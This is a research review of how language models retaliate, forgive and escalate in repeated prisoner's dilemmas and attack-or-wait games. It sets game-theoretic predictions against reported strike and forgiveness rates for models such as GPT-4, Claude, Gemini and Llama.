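# Retaliation and Escalation by Language Models in Repeated-Strike Games

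## What counts as retaliation, and what game theory predicts

A repeated-strike game has several rounds, and in each one a player can harm the other side or hold back. Economists and political scientists have used such games since the 1950s to study price wars, arms races and nuclear crises. In some newer studies, the players are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

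A researcher sends the model a text containing the rules, the payoffs and everything both sides have done so far. The model replies in text, and a script extracts its move, calculates the score, adds the round to the history and sends the longer text back for the next decision. The opponent may be another model, a person or a short fixed program. In most set-ups, the model's only record of earlier rounds is the text it receives.

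The payoffs are also only numbers in the text. Game theory describes a player who wants the points, and whether a language model plays as if it wants them has to be tested. Schelling (1960) acknowledged this limit even for human players in *The Strategy of Conflict*, which made game theory a tool for thinking about nuclear deterrence. He assumed rational players because the assumption produces theory and gives a benchmark for actual behaviour, but he allowed that the result might be a caricature.

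### Measuring retaliation

A strike is any move that harms the other player, from a refusal to cooperate to a simulated nuclear launch. A first strike comes from a player whom nobody has struck yet. Retaliation is a strike made because of an earlier one, and the "because" needs a comparison:

retaliation = P(strike | struck) − P(strike | not struck)

Retaliation is measured as how often a player strikes after a hit minus how often it strikes otherwise. A model that strikes in 60% of rounds after a hit and in 55% of other rounds is very aggressive, but it shows only 5 percentage points of retaliation because it would have struck in most of those rounds anyway. A model that strikes in 30% of rounds after a hit and in 2% of other rounds strikes much less often overall but shows far more retaliation, at 28 points.

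Escalation means making a move more severe than the other side's last move, or than one's own. Identifying it requires an escalation ladder, a list of moves ordered from concession to all-out war. A game with only two moves therefore leaves little room for escalation. Researchers also need to specify which comparison they are making, because the two can give different results. If a state at peace answers an air raid with a blockade, its response is more severe than its own last move but less severe than its enemy's.

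### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The best-known two-move game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, and the first number in each cell is A's payoff:

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A strikes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 for striking and 3 for restraint. If B strikes, A gets 1 for striking and 0 for restraint. Striking pays better either way, the same holds for B, and so two sensible players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. (In the literature the strike usually goes by the name of defection.)

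Repetition changes this, because a player can base its next move on the other's last one. Tit-for-tat opens with restraint and then copies the other player's previous move, so it forgives, meaning it returns to restraint after a hit, as soon as the other player stops striking. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous around 1980, when it won both of the computer tournaments he held for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Grim trigger also opens with restraint but never forgives a hit, striking in every remaining round. Language models differ a good deal in whether they respond to a betrayal like tit-for-tat, like grim trigger, or like neither.

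Both rules can sustain restraint if w, the chance of another round after each one, is high enough. Against grim trigger, lasting restraint has an expected payoff of 3/(1 − w). Striking immediately earns 5, then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Restraint does at least as well once w reaches one half. Tit-for-tat is easier to exploit, since a player can alternate between striking and holding back, which earns 5, then 0, then 5 again. With these payoffs, alternating no longer earns more than restraint once w reaches two thirds.

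The two rules also show that the retaliation formula can understate retaliation that lasts more than one round. Suppose the opponent strikes once in ten rounds, in round 3. Tit-for-tat strikes only in round 4, which gives 100 points of retaliation. Grim trigger strikes in round 4 and in all six rounds after it. It therefore strikes in six of the nine rounds that did not directly follow a hit, and its score falls to about 33 points even though it never stops retaliating. Counting "struck" as "struck at any earlier time" raises grim trigger's score to 100 but lowers tit-for-tat's to about 14. A retaliation rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports the window over which it was counted.

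A worse problem arises when the opponent also reacts. A model might alternate between five rounds of striking and five of holding back, regardless of what the other side does. Against tit-for-tat, each of its strikes draws a hit one round later, often while the model is still in its run of strikes. The formula therefore gives the model 20 points of retaliation, even though it never retaliates. A fixed-history test avoids this problem. The researcher writes the earlier rounds, the model makes only the next decision, and two versions of the history differ only in whether the opponent hit the model.

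### The known last round

The prediction depends as much on what the players know about how many rounds remain, called the horizon, as on the payoffs. If both know that round ten is the last, that round is a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because nothing follows it, and both strike. Nothing that happens in round nine can then affect round ten, so both strike in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. This argument, called backward induction, rules out cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma with a known end.

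*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) applies the argument to threats. A chain has shops in twenty towns and meets a possible rival in each, one after another. If a rival enters, the chain can fight it, at a cost to both, or share the market. In the twentieth town there are no later rivals to deter, so the chain shares. As the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains, everyone knows this in advance, so a reputation for fighting gains the chain nothing in the nineteenth town, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. Common sense, however, favours fighting the first few rivals to deter the rest. Selten found this clash between plausible behaviour and game theory "disturbing", linked it to the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, and thought that only a theory of limited rationality would explain what people do.

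Later theorists mostly changed Selten's assumptions. Trockel (1986) notes that the formal analysis of Selten's own scenario does not support deterrence, and points to later work by Rosenthal, by Kreps and Wilson, and by Milgrom and Roberts. In the last two, rivals are not quite sure whether the chain enjoys fighting, so an ordinary chain can profit from early fights that keep them unsure. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, use this line of work to explain why states fight for honour: a reputation can be worth the losses. An ordinary chain still gives in in the final town, where reputation is worth nothing. Backward induction has not described people well either, and Kamiński (2017) writes that experimental evidence greatly diminished its appeal in some games. A language model that keeps cooperating until near a known end therefore departs from the theory, as many people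 do.

### Deterrence, and why the last round is useful

Deterrence works by the threat of a second strike, which a player can deliver even after taking the first. Schelling therefore counted missiles by how many would be left after an enemy attack. The enemy must also believe that the player would retaliate, which is hard to establish when retaliating would hurt the player too. Schelling describes ways to make the threat credible, such as staking national honour on the reply or laying a "trip wire" that an enemy advance would set off. A threat must also come with a promise not to strike if the enemy complies, because an enemy that expects destruction whatever it does has no reason to comply.

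Retaliating in a repeated game lowers a player's own payoff now but can prevent harm in later rounds. A player who thinks only of future payoffs should therefore retaliate only when the harm prevented outweighs the loss. In the last round there is no later harm to prevent, so such a player has no reason to retaliate.

The last round is therefore useful for testing whether retaliation has a motive other than deterrence. In a prisoner's dilemma, the forward-looking player strikes in the last round whether or not anyone has hit it, since striking yields 5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0. In a game where a strike lowers the striker's own payoff and brings it no benefit, the same player holds back whether or not it has been hit. Being hit makes no difference to its strike rate in either game, so its retaliation is zero. A last-round strike rate that still rises after a hit is evidence of another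 motive, but a last-round strike by itself is not. The motive could be revenge, or the player could be carrying out an earlier threat to keep its word. A researcher can separate these two by comparing games with and without a chance to make threats. A language model may also strike back out of habit, copying a tit-for-tat pattern from earlier rounds of the transcript.

The inference holds only if the model knows that the round is the last and the opponent has no move left. If both sides choose at once, a player that has just been hit may strike in self-defence because it expects another hit. The game must also continue after the first attack. Some attack-or-wait games end at that point, so the other player cannot reply.

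### Striking first out of fear

Besides the obvious motive of greed, a player may strike first out of fear, which is the subject of Schelling's chapter on surprise attack. In his example, a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot first for safety because he fears that the other is about to shoot, or that the other fears the same of him.

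Schelling wanted to know whether such fears can feed on each other in two rational players, and his first answer was that they cannot. Give each player 1 if nobody attacks, h for a successful surprise attack, −h for being the victim of one, and 0 if both attack together, with h below 1. Each side may also attack by mistake or in a fit of irrationality, with a probability P that both of them know. Against an opponent who has chosen restraint, the two courses are worth:

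attack: (1 − P)h

hold back: (1 − P) − Ph

Restraint is better than attack as long as P, the chance of an irrational attack, is below 1 − h. If h is 0.5 and P is 20%, restraint is worth 0.7 and attack 0.4, so the danger doesn't lead either player to attack. If P is 60%, restraint is worth 0.1 and attack 0.2, and both players attack because each can do the same arithmetic. The players switch to attacking once P passes the threshold, rather than through a gradual spiral. Oddly, a player can gain by visibly giving up its own ability to attack by surprise. In the 60% case, this cuts the value of attacking from 0.2 to zero, so restraint becomes the better choice again, and the opponent can see that.

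The spiral appears once the players stop calculating from shared numbers. If each man becomes more nervous and quicker to shoot as the other looks more nervous, the danger compounds. Schelling found that rational players can produce a similar spiral through their warning systems. A radar crew that fears attack will demand less evidence before it calls a blip a bomber, so it is more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and launch. The other side knows this and lowers its own standard of evidence.

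*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that doubt about what the opponent wants can cause a spiral even without false alarms. In its model, two states choose whether to arm. Nearly every type of state would prefer that neither did, but a tiny fraction would arm regardless. States that are almost as aggressive then arm as a precaution against those few, slightly milder ones arm against both groups, and so on. Under some distributions of types, an arms race is certain in the only equilibrium, however rare the truly aggressive states are. When the aggressive types are rare enough, exchanging non-binding messages allows an equilibrium in which the chance of an arms race is close to zero. Such messages would not help against a faulty warning system. They also would not help where striking first brings a large gain, because that game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma and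 the problem becomes deterrence.

A first-strike advantage does not by itself make a crisis unstable. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, grants that if war seems likely enough, a pre-emptive attack may look like "the least of evils", even to a state that expects terrible retaliation. He then studies games that stay completely stable although moving first has its advantages, and gives four general conditions that ensure this stability. Experiments with language models can test for fear by varying the stated chance of an attack and the payoff from surprise. A fearful player strikes first more often when either increases. If neither affects how often a model strikes first, it is striking for some other reason or for no reason.

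### No way out, no known attacker, no intent

Deterrence assumes that the threatened player has a better option than attacking. Schelling warned that an enemy with no tolerable alternative will react "like a trapped lion", and that threatening all-out retaliation for any offence gives an enemy who offends at all every incentive to begin with an all-out strike. Theory therefore predicts that a player running out of options will make sudden, severe strikes that are mostly not responses to earlier hits. In the data, these would appear as first strikes and escalation, with low retaliation. The prospect of ruin need not restrain such a player if it faces ruin either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) derives a version of this for a race to build advanced AI, in which a catastrophe that falls on both sides alike does not affect the decision to move first.

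Deterrence also weakens when the victim is unsure who attacked. If a victim can identify its attacker only one time in four, the attacker expects a quarter of the threatened punishment, and three in four retaliatory strikes may hit someone innocent and make a new enemy. A forward-looking player should therefore retaliate less as its doubt grows, though a vengeful one might not. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026), the closest recent theory, deals instead with uncertainty about who else is present. It considers an agent that has found one neighbour and must strike it, work with it or do neither, while agents it has not seen may attack, help or reply. The option that is best if no unseen agent acts is sure to remain best, whatever else the agent believes, only while the chance of one acting is below a threshold, which is always under one half. In the paper's example of striking a known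 aggressor, the threshold is 0.445 over two later steps and 0.039 over two hundred. The result does not cover the "trapped lion", an agent that knows every option but one would destroy it.

Accidental strikes do the most harm to players that follow simple rules. If one of two peaceful tit-for-tat players strikes by mistake, the other copies the strike, the first copies that, and they alternate strikes until the next accident or the end of the game, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Two grim-trigger players fall to 1 point a round. Punishing an accident cannot deter accidents, so a forward-looking player who is sure that a strike was accidental should let it pass. Usually it cannot be sure, and if it accepted every excuse, its opponent would soon learn to strike on purpose and apologise. It should therefore forgive often but not always, and more readily when the excuse is more believable.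 An experimenter can test whether a model does this by exposing it to the same strike with and without credible evidence that it was a mistake, and comparing how often it strikes back.

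## How models answer betrayal in repeated prisoner's dilemmas

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows retaliation more directly than the other designs in this field, because a betrayed player knows who betrayed it and can respond in the next round. But defecting also earns more points than cooperating in any single round, whatever the opponent does. A model that defects after a betrayal may therefore be retaliating, or it may be trying to score more points.

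### GPT-4 and a single betrayal

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, play ten-round games, with a prompt that stated the number of rounds and labelled the moves with neutral letters. In each round, the players earned 8 points each if both held back and 5 each if both struck. If only one struck, it earned 10 and the other earned nothing. One opponent was a program that struck in round 1 and held back in the other nine.

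GPT-4 held back in round 1, was struck, and then struck in all nine remaining rounds. The finished paper, which Akata, Schulz and colleagues published under the same title in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, also reports that GPT-4 never struck against a program that always held back. The two programs differ only in their round 1 move, so that first strike accounts for the difference in GPT-4's behaviour. This is a very clear case of retaliation, but the researchers used a setting that makes the model's answers nearly deterministic, so each result is close to a single observation.

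Refusing to forgive also raised GPT-4's score. It earned 90 points against the one-time striker, where forgiving from round 2 would have earned 72. The researchers wondered whether the model had missed the opponent's return to cooperation, so they told it in advance that the other player would strike once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then struck in all ten rounds, which earns 95 points, the highest possible score against an opponent that won't retaliate. Its first strike can't be retaliation, because the opponent hadn't struck yet. The nine strikes that followed were the same as in the original version, but here they look like exploitation rather than revenge.

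In another version, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. GPT-4 retaliated in round 2 and went back to cooperating in round 3. The payoffs and the opponent's moves were the same as before, so GPT-4 changed its behavior because it had been told that a defection might be a mistake.

An example with invented numbers shows why that should matter. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile, and a hostile one strikes in 80% of rounds. If peaceful players never strike, one hit proves the opponent hostile, however much restraint follows. If peaceful players strike by mistake in 10% of rounds, a hit cuts the chance that the opponent is peaceful from 50% to 11%, but one restrained round raises it to 36% and a second to 72%. Only a player who allows for mistakes can therefore regain confidence that the opponent is peaceful. GPT-4's nine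 strikes show how it responds to a hit when the prompt offers no innocent explanation, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do where accidents are common.

Alternatively, the added sentence may have suggested forgiving mistakes simply by mentioning them. A control sentence, such as "The other player never makes mistakes," would help distinguish the two explanations. The added sentence also concerned mistakes in general and gave no evidence about this particular hit, which was deliberate.

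Deterrence does not explain GPT-4's grudge well either. A player who retaliates to prevent later defections should play differently in the last round and when the chance of another round changes. Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4's play did not change in either case.

### Forgiveness rates and the length of a feud

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used populations of players instead of a scripted betrayal. They ran seven tournaments, and in most of them two language models competed with ten classic programs, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase high scorers gained copies and low scorers lost them. After each round, the match ended with a probability stated in the prompt, which was 10% in four tournaments, 25% in two and 75% in one. Matches were capped at 30 rounds. The models received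 the payoffs (the standard 3, 0, 5 and 1), the record of the match and the instruction to maximise their total score. They wrote a short rationale before each of their 31,949 moves.

The researchers calculated four rates of restraint for each model, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The rate closest to forgiveness is how often a model held back again after a one-sided hit, when it had held back and the opponent had struck. In the final tournament, where three models played together, Gemini 2.5 Flash held back again after 9.1% of such hits, GPT-4o mini after 47.3% and Claude 3 Haiku after 62.6%.

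The paper also reports a rate of 3.4% for Gemini, which makes the contrast with Claude look starker, but that figure comes from another tournament, in which Claude did not play. GPT-4o mini's rate in that tournament was 15.5%. Both tournaments had a 10% chance of the match ending, and a model saw only the record of its own match, so the opponents are the most likely reason for the difference between the tournaments. Several of the classic programs defect repeatedly, and a model has less reason to hold back after the fifth defection in a row than after a single one. Payne and Alloui-Cros instead attribute the difference to adaptation, with Gemini playing more cooperatively once it works out that its opponents are not simple programs. They may be right, but a change in opponents would shift the rates even without adaptation. They also ran each tournament only once.

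In a simple model where two players take turns deciding whether to retaliate, and each forgives with probability g, a feud lasts 1/g decisions on average. That is about 33 decisions at a forgiveness rate of 3%, 11 at Gemini's 9.1%, 2.1 at GPT-4o mini's rate and 1.6 at Claude's. Matches in these tournaments ran for about ten rounds, so at 3% most feuds would outlast the match.

The picture is too simple, however, because the players move at the same moment and peace requires both to hold back in the same round. A feud also tends to settle into rounds in which both strike. After such a round, Gemini held back 15.1% of the time, GPT-4o mini 16.3% and Claude 39.7%, so the gap between the first two nearly vanishes. A better estimate uses all the relevant rates. Let a be the chance that the victim of a one-sided hit holds back next, b the chance that the striker does, and d the chance that either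 does after both have struck. If two copies of a model play each other, the average number of rounds until both hold back is X after a one-sided hit and Y after mutual strikes, where

X = 1 + (1 − a)(1 − b)Y + [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]X

Y = 1 + (1 − d)²Y + 2d(1 − d)X

Each line is one round, for the coming round, plus the average wait from the state that round leads to. With the rates from the shared tournament, X is about 3 rounds for Claude 3 Haiku, 12 for GPT-4o mini and 49 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o mini often forgives the first strike but rarely stops once both sides are striking, a pattern missed by the simple formula, which made it look almost the same as Claude. The estimate assumes that a model responds only to the last round, which is false for models that see the whole match, so the numbers are better for ranking the models than for predicting a particular game.

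Despite its forgiveness, Claude grew from four copies to five over the final tournament, while Gemini grew from four to six and GPT-4o mini fell to three.

### Answers to every possible last round

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used a fixed-history test, which controls the situations a model meets, whereas a tournament leaves them to chance. They described the previous round to the model and asked only for its next move, repeating the question 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes and for the opening round. The moves were called L and R, and the prompt described the game's length only as "several rounds". In two of the four histories the model had cooperated, and these two differ only in whether the opponent defected and in the resulting points.

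All five models held back every time after mutual restraint. After a one-sided hit, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each struck 50 times out of 50, and Llama 3.3 70B struck 37 times out of 50. The strike rate therefore rose by 100 percentage points for the first four models and 74 for Llama.

The models differ after that. The table shows the percentage rate of restraint after each kind of round and the average number of rounds two copies of a model take to reach peace, calculated as above. The first three rows use rates from Payne and Alloui-Cros's final tournament, and the other four use rates from Pal and colleagues.

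| Model | Both held back | Only the opponent struck | Only the model struck | Both struck | Rounds to peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99 | 63 | 65 | 40 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 47 | 32 | 16 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 9 | 16 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 | 4 |

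The two "never" entries have different causes. Two copies of GPT-4o would strike in every round after the first hit, as two grim-trigger players would. Claude Sonnet 4 follows a rule called Forgiver in the literature, which strikes only after being hit in a round when it held back. If one copy hits another, the victim strikes back in the next round while the first striker holds back, which makes the first striker the new victim. The two copies would alternate strikes until the game ended. If both struck in the same round, both would hold back in the next.

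Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most awkward case for measuring retaliation because its answers come close to win-stay, lose-shift, a rule that repeats a move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. A player following this rule strikes after a one-sided hit because restraint has just earned it nothing. It strikes again after a successful strike, worth 5 points, but tries restraint after mutual strikes, worth 1 point, even though the opponent has just hit it. Such a player gets a perfect retaliation score in the usual comparison while responding only to its own points. Gemini 2.5 Pro held back 42% of the time after both players had struck, but only 2% after it alone had struck, so when it had struck, being hit made it more likely to hold back next.

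When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude Sonnet 4 struck even after a round of mutual restraint if the opponent had betrayed it the round before that. The other four models did not. GPT-5 would hold back after a one-sided hit if it had done the same to the opponent a round earlier. This difference between provoked and unprovoked hits is the closest these data come to showing a sense of whether a hit was deserved. Claude and GPT-4o struck back whether or not they had provoked the hit.

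Llama stopped forgiving altogether and played like grim trigger when the prompt gave a probability that the game would end after each round, whether that probability was 1% or 50%. A forward-looking player might forgive less at 50%, but has no reason to change at 1%.

### Newer models strike back almost every time

Claude 3 Haiku, the most forgiving model in the table, dates from March 2024, and its successors behave differently. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds. The models played against fixed programs, and 16 of them also played each other. For the cooperation games, Affonso calculated how often a model held back after its opponent held back, and how often it did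 so after its opponent struck. The difference between the two rates is the retaliation measure used here.

| Model | Restraint after restraint (%) | Restraint after a strike (%) | Retaliation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8 | 0.4 | 62 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5 | 6.1 | 6 |
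| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | −8 |

Claude models' reputation as forgiving players rests on Claude 3 Haiku, a small, early model that forgave 63% of one-sided strikes. Claude Sonnet 4 forgave none of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 forgave 4.5% of all strikes. Some of the drop from Haiku to Opus comes from the measure, because Affonso counts every strike by the opponent, including those of a program that always strikes, which would be foolish to forgive. But Haiku held back 40% of the time even after mutual strikes, so the measure can't account for the whole drop.

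GPT-5 Nano, the most aggressive model in the table, strikes in at least 98% of rounds whatever the opponent does, so its strike rate can barely rise in retaliation. Gemini 2.0 Flash also struck most of the time regardless of the opponent's moves. Gemini 3 Flash holds back against peaceful opponents, so its strike rate has room to rise when they strike. Retaliation rose from 6 points to 83 between the two Gemini versions because the newer model is more cooperative.

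Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and compares them to grim trigger. The rates are not enough to conclude this, because tit-for-tat also holds back in 0% of rounds that follow a strike, yet it resumes restraint once the opponent does. To tell the two strategies apart, researchers have to check what a model does after the opponent has struck and then returned to restraint, as in the test that GPT-4 failed.

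Affonso describes a fall in restraint in OpenAI's models from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but Nano is a smaller class of model than Mini. Among the Mini models, restraint still fell steeply, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. The larger GPT-5.4 is back at 48.4%. Affonso also warns that a firm moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but the strike rate slightly less than doubles, from about 50% to 94%.

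The studies disagree outright about Llama 3.3 70B. In the fixed-history test, it always held back after mutual restraint and forgave a quarter of one-sided hits. In Affonso's data, it struck in 86% of rounds after the opponent had held back, and slightly less often after a hit. The known end of the game seems unlikely to explain the difference, because Llama held back in every round when Pal and colleagues ran games of exactly ten rounds between models. The pooling of games may explain it. Affonso's cooperation category has ten games, only four of them prisoner's dilemmas, and includes a game about whether to visit a crowded bar, in which "cooperation" means something else. Affonso also let the models' answers vary more from one call to the next. Until someone runs the two protocols side by side, a forgiveness rate for Llama is of little use without the name of the study it came from. The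 estimates for Affonso's nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, are also rough, because each played only one game per pairing.

### What a longer record does

In the experiments above, the models saw anything from one past round to the entire game. This matters for forgiveness, because a model can't retaliate for a betrayal that is no longer in its prompt. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the record directly, showing models between 0 and 80 past rounds. They tested seven openly available models, with two or three copies of the same model playing each other for up to 500 rounds. The prompt told the players to aim for long-term rewards and said that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another.

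In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, the model held back less often when it saw more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, held back in 92.1% of its prisoner's dilemma decisions when it saw two past rounds, and in 20.6% when it saw 80. Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional stray strike draws a strike in reply, which stays in the prompt for dozens of rounds when the window is long and makes further strikes more likely. With a two-round window, both strikes soon drop out of the prompt.

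The evidence for the prisoner's dilemma itself is weaker than for the headline result. Liu and colleagues list the other six models as steadily cooperative in that game, though elsewhere they count one of the six, Mistral-7B, as declining in all four games. Most of the decline in cooperation occurred in the other games, such as one where players contribute to a common pot. A falling cooperation rate also doesn't show why models cooperate less, since either longer cycles of retaliation or more first strikes would produce it.

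To test whether the prompt's length or its content had reduced the models' restraint, Liu and colleagues replaced the record with invented rounds of cooperation and kept the prompt equally long. The models regained much of their restraint, so a long prompt alone does not make them hostile. The test can't distinguish a grudge from ordinary reciprocity, though, because a tit-for-tat player would also hold back if shown a false record of cooperation. The researchers also found that restraint often declined less when they stopped the models from reasoning in writing before each move.

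They then trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all taken from the common-pot game. With 80 rounds of history, restraint rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points across the four games, including three not covered in training. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning, not their final move, but 98% ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to look ahead, or it may mostly have learned to cooperate. Testing it against a player that strikes on purpose would help distinguish the two, since a model that had only learned to cooperate would keep cooperating despite the strikes.

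### Strikes for profit and strikes in reply

Some strikes in these experiments are plainly not replies to an earlier strike. In the games of exactly ten rounds that Pal and colleagues ran, every model held back in every round, except that GPT-5 struck in the last round of each of its games. Its opponent had not struck it and had no turn left to respond. Gemini 3 Pro behaved similarly in Affonso's data, holding back more than 54% of the time in each round through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still held back 57% of the time in round 10. These last-round figures pool all opponents. Splitting them by whether the opponent had just struck would test whether models retaliate for reasons beyond deterrence.

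A shorter expected match can also turn a retaliating model into one that simply strikes. When the chance of the match ending rose to 75% per round, Gemini 2.5 Flash held back in only 2.2% of its moves, and almost none of its strikes were retaliation. This switch agrees with the theory. With these payoffs, holding back is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least one half, even against grim trigger, and here it was 25%. GPT-4o mini held back in 95.7% of its moves in the same tournament, and the selection rule eliminated it by the third phase.

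Even in longer games, only part of a model's striking depends on the opponent. In the final tournament of Payne and Alloui-Cros, when Gemini had held back in the previous round, it struck 1% of the time if the opponent had also held back and 91% of the time if the opponent had struck. When Gemini had struck in the previous round, those rates were 84% and 85%. The opponent's first strike therefore starts a run of strikes by Gemini, but further strikes do almost nothing to sustain it. Claude 3 Haiku's runs are much shorter. After striking, it struck again 35% of the time if the opponent had held back and 60% of the time if the opponent had struck, so it still responds to the opponent during a run.

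*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) defines retaliation as a strike in the round after the opponent's strike, without subtracting how often the model strikes anyway. The paper entered language models in a tournament against 240 classic strategies and describes them as nice, provocable and generous, but its text gives no rates for retaliation or forgiveness. In another experiment, the opponent switched from cooperating to striking mid-game. The models' restraint fell by about 20% immediately and then slowly recovered, which is an odd response to an opponent that has turned hostile. The paper also contradicts itself on whether models or people adapt faster, so it is safest to conclude little from it beyond that models respond to such a switch.

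The written rationales that Payne and Alloui-Cros collected offer another way to look for motives. The ones they quote from before a strike are mostly about points and safety. In one, Gemini notes eight rounds of mutual strikes, expects a ninth, and strikes because holding back would gain it nothing. In another, it identifies an opponent that alternates between the two moves and works out that striking scores higher whichever move comes next. In these examples, Gemini uses earlier hits as evidence of what the opponent will do and hardly mentions punishment. This fits the reading that a change in what a hit implied was enough to make GPT-4 hold back again after it was told about mistakes.

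Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' rationales cause their moves, partly because errors in the rationales carry through to the decisions. In the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini once miscalculated the expected length of a match as four rounds instead of 1.33 and cooperated, which was unusual for that tournament. In a different match, an OpenAI model cooperated to continue what it described as four rounds of mutual cooperation, but the opponent had defected in the previous round. In the statistics, that move counts as cooperation after a defection, although by its own account the model was not forgiving one.

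## Games of attacking or waiting

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) studies a game in which two agents, both run by the same language model, choose "attack" or "do nothing" at the same time in each round. The game ends after the first round in which either agent attacks, and Chupilkin counts this as a war. An agent that is attacked therefore has no chance to retaliate, whereas a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can respond on the next turn. If neither agent attacks, the program stops the game after round 10, but the agents know only that the number of rounds is unknown.

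The agents see a ranking of outcomes instead of points. From best to worst, the outcomes are attacking while the other does nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. Three variants each add one thing to this baseline: a third agent, a statement that the game lasts exactly ten rounds, or a channel for public messages. Each of four models played 20 games of each version, 320 in all.

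| | Baseline | Three players | Known end | Messages | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: games ending in war (%) | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 96.3 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 | 75.0 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 32.5 |
| All models | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 | 72.2 |
| Agents that attacked (%) | 49 | 62 | 83 | 26 | 56 |
| Wars that began in round 1 | 51 of 52 | 59 of 65 | 60 of 80 | 33 of 34 | 203 of 231 |

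(The rates for each model and version follow from the pooled rates that Chupilkin gives with one model left out at a time. The share of agents that attacked follows from his counts of attackers.)

All of these attacks are first strikes, because an attack ends the game. An agent that reaches round 2 can therefore infer that nobody has attacked. Agents have no chance to retaliate or forgive, and they can't escalate because their only moves are to attack or wait.

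At baseline, 51 of the 52 wars began in round 1, before the agents had seen each other act, so those attacks must have come from how the models understood the rules and what they expected. Of the 29 baseline games that got through round 1 without war, only one later ended in war. The peace may have lasted partly because each agent's prompt contained its own earlier explanations, and a model that has just read its own argument for keeping the peace will probably repeat it.

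### A third player, a channel and a known end

One attacker is enough to start a war, so a third player raises the war rate even if nobody becomes more aggressive. GPT-5 Mini's baseline rate of 75% matches two agents that each attack half the time. Three such agents would go to war in 87.5% of games, and the actual rate was 95%, a difference of one or two games out of 20. Counting attackers instead of wars removes this effect. The share of agents that attacked rose from 49% to 62%, so a third player did make the models more aggressive, though by somewhat less than it appears from the war rates. Sonnet is the clearest case, going from no wars to six, while GPT-5's rise from 95% to 100% is a difference of one game.

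The same arithmetic explains most of the pattern of attacks. If each agent had attacked independently at the rate implied by its model's war rate, about 26 of the 52 baseline wars would have had two attackers. The actual number was 27, and the other 25 wars had one attacker. Chupilkin takes this split as a sign that the wars had different strategic origins, but independent attacks would produce nearly the same one. With messages, 27 of the 34 wars had only one attacker, which is also roughly what to expect, since two attacks seldom coincide when each is less likely. The many three-way attacks in the three-player game, which Chupilkin calls escalation, differ from other attacks in the number of attackers and not in severity.

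The war rate was 65% without messages and 42.5% with them, a fall that Chupilkin credits to signalling and trust. However, an agent writes its message together with its move, and the other agent sees that message only in later rounds, so neither had read a message when choosing in round 1. Yet the number of first-round wars fell from 51 to 33. This is the entire reduction, because one further war began later in each version. The content of the messages therefore can't have prevented those 18 wars. The prospect of talking may have done so, or the models may have taken the mention of a public channel as a hint that the game was about cooperating. A control in which the agents write to a log that nobody else will read would help separate these explanations.

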